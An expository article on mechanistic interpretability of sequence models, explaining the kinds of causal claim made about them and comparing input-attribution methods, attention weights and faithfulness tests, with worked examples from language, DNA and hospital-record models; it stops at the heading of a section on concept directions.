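# Mechanistic interpretation of deep sequence models and when it supports causal claims

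## Sequence models and the three kinds of causal claim made about them

A sequence model is a neural network that makes predictions from an ordered list of tokens. The tokens may be words or pieces of words, the bases in a strand of DNA, or the events in a patient's medical record. The model may predict the next token or a single outcome, such as whether the patient survives. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit the data. The model's developers don't write the rules it uses to make predictions, and they mostly cannot read those rules from the weights.

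Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands a network's mechanisms if that knowledge lets them predict its behaviour, control it, or design a better network. "Mechanism" is a causal word. Saying that part of a network drives a prediction implies that the prediction would change if that part changed. It therefore matters what kind of change the writer means and what evidence they have for the claim.

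### How a transformer gets from tokens to scores

Most current language models are transformers. When one has to continue the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and would go with "is".

The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, in a learned table. Many transformers then add a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the table contains no information about word order. Each position now has a running vector, and every later part of the network adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers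 have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds two kinds of thing. Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

and adds the result to the running vector there. Here $x_j$ is the running vector at position $j$, the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that fixes what the head takes from each vector and in what form it passes it on. Other learned matrices set the weights, by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at each $j$. Where a head takes information from is therefore a separate matter from what it takes. The sum stops at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it. In the example, a head at "cabinet" could put most of its weight on "keys" and bring over the fact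 that the word is plural.

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the running vector. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Out comes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives probabilities. It follows that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

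$$z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}} = \log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

Researchers often use this logit difference as the outcome of an experiment because it isolates the choice between two answers from changes in the scores of other tokens. A model that predicts a single event, such as death, instead ends in a smaller layer that produces a score for that event.

Since every component contributes by addition, the final score is a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum out in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It is exact only if one treats the scaling factor in the normalisation step as a constant. Each term counts only what a component adds to the score directly, so the list of terms is not a list of causes. Suppose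 an early head copies the information that "keys" is plural to the last position, and a later feed-forward layer uses it to raise the score of "are". The early head's own term may be close to zero, even though the model would get the verb wrong without that head.

Besides transformers, sequence models include recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), and newer state-space models, both of which process tokens in order and update a state as they go. Convolutional networks, which are common in work on DNA, compute the output at each position from a window of neighbours. The same causal questions apply to all these models, but the components one can intervene on differ.

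### Three claims about one prediction

Suppose a model is trained on hospital records to predict whether a patient will die. Its input is a list of coded events, including one for receiving oxygen therapy. When that code appears, the predicted risk of death goes up. This increase could prompt at least three different claims.

One kind of causal claim is that changing an input token changes the model's output. For example, the predicted risk falls when we remove the oxygen code from the record and run the model again.

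Another kind of causal claim, about the mechanism, is that a particular direction or component carries that change inside the model. For example, one attention head might move information from the position of the oxygen code to the final position, where that information raises the risk score.

The last is about the world: this event causes that outcome. Giving a patient oxygen makes the patient more likely to die.

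Few people would accept the claim about the world on this evidence, because doctors give oxygen to patients who are already struggling to breathe. The severity of the illness is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (the treatment) and the supposed effect (the death). Training favours any token that improves the prediction, and the oxygen code does so whether oxygen harms patients, saves them or does nothing. Deleting the code from a record is also an intervention on a document and has no effect on the patient.

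One claim can hold while another fails in other ways too. Oxygen might affect survival while the model makes no use of the code, because a blood-oxygen reading elsewhere in the record already supplies the same information. The claim about the input can hold while a given claim about the mechanism fails, if the change affects the prediction through a different part of the model. A head may also carry a real increase in risk that another component cancels, so that deleting the token has no visible effect.

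All of these claims fit a single definition of cause, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes from the interventionist school in philosophy of science: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. The claims differ in which system they describe. In claims about the input or the mechanism, X and Y are tokens, activations or scores inside a computer, while in claims about the world they are events such as a treatment and a death. Even a well-run experiment on one system gives no direct evidence about the other.

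### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Within any one system there is a further distinction, about the kind of question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to interpretability research. Their central rule is that evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. For the model that has to choose between "is" and "are", the questions could be these:

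- Association: across many sentences, do the activations at the last position predict which verb the model will score higher?
- Intervention: if an experimenter replaces those activations with ones from a sentence with a singular subject, does the model shift towards "is"?
- Counterfactual: in this particular run, where the model produced "are", would it have produced "is" if those activations had been the singular ones?

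Recording activations and looking for patterns gives evidence of association. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations at some layer whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If it succeeds, then grammatical number is decodable from that layer. Joshi and colleagues would claim no more than that, because the result does not establish that the layer computes number or that anything later in the network depends on it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the gap with an analogy. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Confounding, as in the hospital example, can also occur inside the network. An earlier layer may compute something that affects both the activations under study and the choice of verb, correlating the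 two even if neither influences the other.

Pearl's notation distinguishes association from intervention. Association concerns $p(y \mid h)$, the probability of an output among runs where the activations happened to be $h$. Intervention concerns $p(y \mid do(h := h'))$, the probability of that output when the experimenter sets the activations to $h'$ and lets the rest of the network run. Millière and Buckner describe an early case similar to the example, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to locate activations associated with subject-verb agreement and then modified them, which improved the model's agreement. A result like this supports the claim that changing these activations in this way changes the verb, on average, over the sentences tested. It does not show that the model needs these activations, or that they are the only route by which number affects the verb, because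 a second pathway might do the same job. It also does not show that the effect extends to untested kinds of sentences.

A counterfactual claim is about one run, and its difference from an interventional claim is easiest to see when the model samples its next word at random. One way to sample is to add a random draw from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and pick the word with the largest total, which reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "are" and 1.0 for "is", and the draws are 0.9 and 0.2. The totals are 2.9 and 1.2, so the model produces "are". An intervention then changes the logits to 1.2 and 1.6. The interventional claim is about fresh draws, over which the model would produce "is" about 60% of the time. The counterfactual claim keeps the draws from the original run, so the totals are 2.1 and 1.8 and the word is still "are".

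Pearl's method for answering such questions is to infer the background conditions of the actual run, change the variable of interest, and recompute with those conditions held fixed. Two papers apply it to language models. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the noise values from the original generation. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) starts from existing text and infers noise that could have produced it. Both methods assume that the model samples tokens using the Gumbel procedure. A different sampler could produce the same output probabilities on every input but different counterfactuals.

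Joshi and colleagues hold that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims in counterfactual wording, because swapping an activation performs only the middle step of the recipe for counterfactuals. That seems right for sampled text but too strict for the raw scores, or logits. Once the input is fixed, computing the logits involves no randomness, so there is no hidden noise to infer, and rerunning the same sentence with one activation replaced gives the scores that run would have produced. The objection applies again when the claim is about a concept instead of a vector, as in "had the model treated the subject as singular, it would have produced 'is'". The network's equations have no variable called "treated the subject as singular", so a researcher has to propose one and specify how it relates to the activations, which is an extra assumption. Joshi and colleagues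 list it as an open question when activation swapping and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers.

### Estimands, and what it takes to identify one

Two terms from statistics help to keep a claim in line with its evidence. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it perfectly. "Does this head handle agreement?" has no estimand yet. This does:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\, D(s;\ do(h := h'_s)) - D(s) \,\big]$$

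Here $s$ ranges over a stated set of sentences with plural subjects, $D$ is the logit difference between "are" and "is", $h$ is the output of the head at the last position, and $h'_s$ is the same head's output on a singular version of the sentence. With other sentences, another replacement value or another outcome, $\tau$ is a different quantity and may well have a different sign. Two teams that make different choices can therefore report opposite findings about "what the head does" and both be correct.

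A quantity is identified if the evidence and the stated assumptions together narrow it to one value, and the term applies to explanations too. Joshi and colleagues describe this using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. In their example, looking at two iron filings, weighing them and picking them up cannot distinguish the magnetised one from the other, but a magnet can. Probe accuracy has the same limitation as weighing, because a network that uses grammatical number and one that encodes it without using it can produce the same accuracy.

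More data would not resolve this ambiguity. Adding sentences only makes an average more precise. Similarly, hospital records alone do not identify the effect of oxygen on survival, even with another million patients. Identifying it requires a different kind of evidence, such as a randomized trial, or a defensible assumption about what drives both treatment and death.

The quantity $\tau$, by contrast, is very well identified, because researchers can compute it for a chosen set of sentences by running the model. They go beyond $\tau$ when they conclude that "this head is the agreement mechanism", which also requires the head to be necessary and unique. Joshi and colleagues found that this kind of overreach was common when they coded the claims in published papers.

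### Exact experiments that still need interpreting

In a neural network, an experimenter can set one activation to any value while leaving everything upstream of it unchanged, then compare runs of the same input with and without the change. Interventions in most sciences are less precise. A drug, for example, reaches tissues besides its target, and the same patient cannot be observed both taking it and not taking it. Because the experimenter chooses the activation's value, nothing else can have influenced it, so that activation is not confounded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's observations as exact and its experiments as perfectly reproducible, and they find it strange that understanding remains so hard to get.

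Finding a causal link inside a network is too easy to be informative on its own. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, so a map of these links only reproduces the network's wiring diagram, which is already known. The interesting questions are how large an effect is, how specific it is to one behaviour, and what the changed quantity represents, and none of the answers can be read directly off the network.

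Choosing a unit of analysis is one of the steps that requires assumptions. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse to work with, so the parts named in the architecture are probably not the natural parts of the computation. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space of the residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and a researcher who wants to study "the plural direction" needs some further reason for picking one direction over another.

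Joshi and colleagues warn that an intervention also changes how the rest of the network processes what it receives, so the measured effect can depend on where the replacement activation came from and how strongly the experimenter applied it. A vector that no real sentence would produce can make later layers behave in ways they never do in normal use.

Even a well-chosen replacement usually differs from the original activations in more than one property. Activations from "The dog near the fence" differ from those for "The keys to the cabinet" in grammatical number, but also in which objects the phrase mentions and whether any of them is alive. If swapping them in makes the model more likely to predict "is", the swap caused that change, but it may not have done so through grammatical number. Taking the replacement from "The key to the cabinet" makes it much safer to infer that number was responsible,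 though the token "key" still differs from "keys" in more than its number.

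## Attributing a prediction to positions in the input

The simplest causal claim about a prediction is that changing some part of the input would change the prediction. Attribution methods quantify this by scoring how much each input position contributed to a given output.

The output has to be a single number, such as the logit difference between "are" and "is", or the log-probability of a whole answer. Some DNA models instead predict a profile, with a value for every position along the sequence. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn that how a researcher reduces the profile to one number can strongly affect the scores.

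Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever is being studied. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* on the grounds that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a case where the cause was absent.

In the formulas below, $F$ is the function from the input to the output number, $x$ is the actual input and $x'$ is the baseline. Position $i$ holds a vector $x_i$. In a language model, this is the token's embedding. In a DNA model, it is usually a one-hot vector of four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others.

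### The methods and their costs

The gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as one nudges each number in $x_i$. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

$$G_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F(x)$$

Gradient times input scores each input value $x_i$ by multiplying it by the slope of the output with respect to $x_i$. In a linear model, the slope is the coefficient, so the product is exactly what that input contributes. In a neural network, the product estimates how much the output would fall if $x_i$ shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same throughout. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for all positions, so the method suits very long inputs and first searches through large datasets. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study internal activations rediscovered the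 same calculation and named it attribution patching.

Integrated gradients drops the assumption of a constant slope. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points, which takes $m$ forward and backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking the sum every time. With a zero baseline and a single point at the input, the method reduces to gradient times input.

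Occlusion replaces one token and runs the model again:

$$O_i = F(x) - F(x_{i \to r})$$

Here $r$ is the replacement, which may be a blank, another word, or nothing if the token is deleted. The method takes one run for the original input and one for each position. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it needs no gradients, so it also works on a model that one can only query. It is the natural choice for testing whether a token matters when the rest of the input stays in place. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define influence as the effect of removal. Under that definition, every other method is an approximation to this one.

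In silico mutagenesis is occlusion for DNA, where there are few enough possible replacements to try them all. It replaces the letter at each position with each of the other three and records the change in the output. A sequence of 200 letters needs 600 runs besides the original. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Enformer as taking 196,608 letters at once, which would require almost 590,000 runs. For models of that size, people tend to restrict the search to a short stretch or use gradients to find candidates. When the question is about particular mutations and the runs are feasible, there is little reason to use another method.

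Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. One starts from the baseline, puts the real tokens in one at a time, and notes how much the output changes when token $i$ goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[F(x_{P\cup\{i\}}) - F(x_{P})\big]$$

The sum runs over the orders $\pi$, $P$ is the set of positions that come before $i$ in that order, and $x_P$ is the input with real tokens at the positions in $P$ and baseline tokens elsewhere. These scores are also complete. Calculating them exactly requires the output for each of the $2^n$ subsets of positions, which is over a million for 20 tokens. Sampling some of the orders instead takes about $n$ runs per order. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, relies on approximations like this, and *Applied Explainability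 for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is still computationally demanding on long text. Shapley values are best suited to a few large units that may interact, such as the sentences of a prompt.

| Method | Cost for $n$ positions | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Screening long inputs or many inputs |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20–300 forward and backward passes | Dividing up a whole change in output |
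| Occlusion | $n+1$ forward passes | The effect of losing one token |
| In silico mutagenesis | $3n+1$ forward passes | The effect of particular DNA mutations |
| Shapley values | $2^n$ forward passes, or about $n$ per sampled order | A few units that may interact |

### Two inputs that do the same job

These methods can disagree completely about a very simple function. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

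with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and either input alone is enough to bring it to 1. The hospital model would behave like this if an oxygen code and a low blood-oxygen reading could each raise the predicted risk to its ceiling.

- Gradient times input: at (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the point where the function goes flat. Both gradients are 0, so the scores are 0 and 0.
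- Removing one input: $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,0)$ are both still 1, so the scores are again 0 and 0.
- Integrated gradients: the path from baseline to input passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the function equals $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards. They average 0.5, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5.
- Shapley values: if $x_1$ goes in first, the output rises by 1 and $x_2$ then adds nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ gets the 1 and $x_1$ gets nothing. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5.

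These answers are all correct, but they answer different questions. The gradient measures whether a tiny change in one input affects the output at this point. Removal tests whether the output changes when one input is removed and the other stays. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total change from the baseline among the inputs, and an input's share is not the effect of any particular intervention. Removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two zeros do not mean that the model ignores both inputs. Similarly, the value of 0.5 does not mean that deleting $x_1$ would halve the output.

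By contrast, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ requires both inputs. At (1, 1), removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0, so removal gives each input a score of 1, as does gradient times input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input 0.5, as before, so their scores can't distinguish a model in which either input is enough from one in which both are necessary.

Comparing single and double removals does distinguish the redundant pair from the pair that has to work together. The quantity $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. Nagai and colleagues list the DNA version of this comparison, second-order in silico mutagenesis, among the ways to find interactions that additive scores miss. The number of model runs grows quickly with sequence length, and testing all pairs of changes in a 200-letter sequence takes 179,100 runs.

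Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller number on the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

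### Choosing what to put in a token's place

All of these scores depend on the values that replace the input. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the redundant function above already outputs 1 at the baseline, so there is no change in output to explain, and integrated gradients gives both positions a score of 0.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is the zero vector. They reason that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance, though they acknowledge that no real sentence produces this input. They also want the baseline's score to be close to zero, but add that this isn't sufficient. For example, a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture of a microscope can make its score for "elephant" zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect that change.

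Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, compared two baselines for integrated gradients, one with every feature at zero and the other with every feature at its minimum. The minimum generally did better, but they see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model. This is true of a baseline meant for all purposes, but a specific question often determines which baseline to use. For a question about grammatical number, for example, "key" is a much better replacement for "keys" than a zero vector.

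Replacements can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The output may change because the network was not trained on phrases like "The to the cabinet". Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for tests that delete parts of an image. They suspected that it also affects Shapley values, because computing them requires running the model on many mixtures of input and baseline.

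One remedy is to generate replacements that look natural. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence to a vector and reconstructs the sentence from it. They perturbed the vector to get similar sentences, ran the model being explained on them, and fitted a regression that predicted each output token from which of the original input tokens remained. To test the method, they treated a pronunciation dictionary as the model and used similarly spelled words as the variants. They then compared the inferred links between letters and sounds with hand labels for 100 words. The error rate was about ten points higher than that of an alignment system trained on the entire dictionary.

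With natural replacements, several words change together, so the score for any single word depends on how well the regression describes the model. A generator that reads the rest of the sentence may also restore the information that the replacement was meant to remove. Nagai and colleagues describe another option in genomics, which is to insert the pattern of interest into many randomised sequences and average the results so that accidental patterns in any one background cancel out.

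When inputs are correlated, computing Shapley values also requires choosing how to fill in missing inputs. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two always match and are 1 half the time. One version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values typical of the data, given the known inputs. Knowing that $x_2 = 1$ then implies that $x_1 = 1$, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. For the input (1, 1), both inputs therefore get a score of 0.25, even though the model never uses $x_2$. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found this problem. The other version fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones. It correctly gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0, but it has to run the model on (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. The second version is the right one for causal claims about the model, because the first mixes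 the model's behaviour with facts about the data.

### Saturation and gradients that leave the DNA alphabet

The flat region in the example with two redundant inputs is a case of saturation, which can also happen with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Probabilities saturate in the same way. The derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%. The gradient of the probability can therefore be tiny for the input tokens that made $p$ high, which is another reason to use logit differences.

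A less obvious problem with DNA models is that part of the gradient can be arbitrary. Each letter is a vector like (1, 0, 0, 0), and the four numbers at a position always add up to one. Every valid letter, and every probabilistic mixture of letters, therefore lies on a flat surface called a simplex. The gradient includes the network's slope in the direction that leads off this surface, but the network never receives an input there during training or use, so that slope can take any value without harming its predictions.

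Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove it by subtracting the mean of the four gradients at each position $l$:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T at some position are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and the sequence has an A there. Gradient times input gives a score of 0.9, which makes the position look important. Subtracting the mean of 0.8 gives corrected gradients of 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, so the position hardly matters. The original gradient was nearly perpendicular to the surface, at an angle of about 85°.

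Large angles were common. In a deep convolutional network trained on synthetic sequences, about 20–40% of the positions in each attribution map had gradients more than 30° off the surface, 10–20% were more than 45° off, and 5–15% were more than 60° off. The figures were similar for networks trained on real measurements of where proteins bind DNA. Majdandzic and colleagues had planted known binding patterns in the synthetic sequences, so they could compare the maps with the truth. They trained each network design 50 times, and the correction consistently improved the match for simple gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods. This is good evidence that the correction removes noise, though a network might use only some of the planted patterns, in which case a perfect match would be the wrong target.

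They recommend always applying the correction, but note that its effect is often subtle and that it doesn't remove other sources of noise. In the example, the estimated effect of changing A to C is $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$ before the correction and $-0.1 - 0.1 = -0.2$ after it, because subtracting the same constant from both scores doesn't change their difference. The correction matters when interpreting the score for a single letter, which is what most attribution maps show. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need it, since it only runs the network on valid letters.

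In 2026, Nagai and colleagues listed the correction as a standard remedy, along with gauge fixing, which uses a fixed convention to separate the contributions of single letters from those of interactions without changing the model's function. They also describe a problem that neither method solves, which is that gradients are unstable where the learned function is rough. This can happen even in a model that predicts held-out data well, because training rewards accurate predictions, not smooth functions.

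### Attention weights as an explanation

A transformer computes attention weights $a_{ij}$ on every run, and they are easily read as attributions. However, a large weight on "keys" does not by itself show that "keys" mattered to the prediction.

The architecture itself gives reasons to doubt that attention weights show how much each token influences a prediction. A large weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies, $x_j W_{OV}$, is small or if later layers don't use it. After the first layer, the running vector at position $j$ also contains information from other positions, so weight on a position is not the same as weight on its token. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related point in 2017 about recurrent networks with attention, where a token can also influence the output through the recurrent state.

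In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions across a variety of language tasks. They found that learned attention weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention weights could give equivalent predictions for the same input.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent models:

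- replace the learned weights with uniform ones, to see whether the task needs attention at all
- retrain with different random seeds, to see how much attention weights vary anyway
- plug frozen attention weights into a separate diagnostic model, to see whether they carry useful information
- train a complete model to predict well while using different attention weights

Alternative weights existed but performed poorly in the diagnostic model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation. This is a weaker claim than saying that attention explains a model's predictions.

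Both of Jain and Wallace's arguments have gaps. The comparison with gradients is only valid if gradients measure importance correctly, but a gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. The alternative weights show that more than one pattern of attention can produce the same prediction, but they don't show that the weights the model used had no effect. The objection still holds against the common practice of presenting attention weights as measures of importance, because nobody had shown that they were.

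Surveys from the next few years left the debate open. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

In more recent work, Cohen-Wang and colleagues give each attention head a coefficient and score each part of the input by the weighted sum of the attention it receives from all heads. To learn the coefficients, they delete random parts of many inputs, measure how much the probability of the model's answer changes, and fit the coefficients to predict those changes. In one example, the model has to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to the three distances in the answer, while two others attend to apparently unrelated text. Averaging over all heads can be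 quite inaccurate, but the learned combination does about as well as methods that delete parts of every new input, which take several times as much compute.

Attention weights contain usable information about influence, but one has to intervene to learn which heads to trust. Without interventions, an attention map is at best a guess about what would happen if one changed the input.

### What complete attributions cannot guarantee

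Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution can be complete, meaning that it accounts for all of the output, and still give no information about how the model behaves near the input.

Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 1. Any complete method must then give the input a score of 1. The function might be a straight line, so that a small increase in the input raises the output, or it might climb to 2 at the halfway point and then fall to 1, so that a small increase lowers the output. The score is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. With more inputs, the argument also uses linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would have had alone.

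The theorem is about a user who tries to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, such as "increasing" and "decreasing", from the attribution alone. For any method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP, and for any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correctly rejecting it. A user could do equally well by ignoring the model and flipping a coin. The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough to contain simple piecewise-linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

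These guarantees are for the worst case, which training may rarely produce, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in more ordinary models. For a family of very simple polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and tested whether attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect or whether the feature mattered locally. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

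None of the datasets was text or DNA, and a DNA position has only four possible values, so the theorem doesn't carry over to sequence models without more work. The underlying worry still applies, because the functions $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ and $x_1x_2$ get identical complete attributions when inputs are restricted to 0 or 1, yet respond in opposite ways to the removal of one input.

Despite this result, all the standard methods are correct for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For any well-defined question, one can also run the model on the changed inputs as often as necessary. In the paper's example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output of a suitably smooth model by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the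 number of features that may change together, so this is not a general solution for long inputs. But the possible single-letter mutations in a DNA sequence form a finite list, and in silico mutagenesis tries them all.

### Recent tests on language models

Tests of attribution usually remove the tokens with high scores and measure how much the output changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a popular version that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. This version keeps more of the text for methods that give higher scores overall. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients, and the random scores did better on sufficiency, which is how well the retained tokens preserve the output.

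Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text, then compared methods on five datasets using two openly available language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method consistently scored highest on sufficiency. On one of the two models, gradient times input and integrated gradients both averaged 0.504, raw attention from the last layer averaged 0.493, and random scores averaged 0.427. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. It is unclear whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words incorrectly.

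Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the high-scoring tokens are removed. On one of the models, integrated gradients and random scores tied at 0.499. The setup may be partly responsible, because Huang and Chan used 16 steps for integrated gradients, and the method's inventors suggest at least 20. The test also sets embeddings to zero, so it has the same problem with unnatural inputs as the methods it evaluates.

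Attribution is more complicated when a language model writes out its reasoning, because a prompt token may affect the final answer only through the text the model wrote in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) handles this by linking each generated token to earlier ones and following the links back to the prompt. In tests on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the consistency is encouraging, and the reason for the improvement is plausible.

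Agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with the effects of direct interventions. Agreement among the methods did not track agreement with the causal effects. The attributions recovered an inserted sentiment signal at well above chance, but failed to locate deletions. This evidence is indirect, because the paper scored learned features inside a network instead of input tokens. For the redundant pair of inputs, gradients and single removals both give 0 and 0, so someone who took their agreement as confirmation would wrongly conclude that neither input mattered.

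### The claim that a good attribution supports

Occlusion and in silico mutagenesis directly measure how a specified replacement in the input changes the model's output. For example, they might show that replacing "keys" with "key" in "The keys to the cabinet" lowers the model's logit difference between "are" and "is" by a certain amount. Gradient times input predicts such an effect, and checking the prediction by replacing the few highest-scoring tokens usually takes little compute. With integrated gradients and Shapley values, the scores sum to the effect of replacing the whole input with the baseline. Each score is a share of that effect assigned by a particular rule, so a claim about one token still requires running the model with that token replaced.

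The same limit applies in biology. Zhao and colleagues write that attribution in plant genomics represents the model's sensitivity, not protein binding or the function of a stretch of DNA in the living plant. Attribution supports a claim about how much a particular replacement in a given input changes the model's output. Whether the predicted effect of a mutation matches its effect in an experiment has to be tested separately.

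## Finding a concept's direction in the model's embeddings

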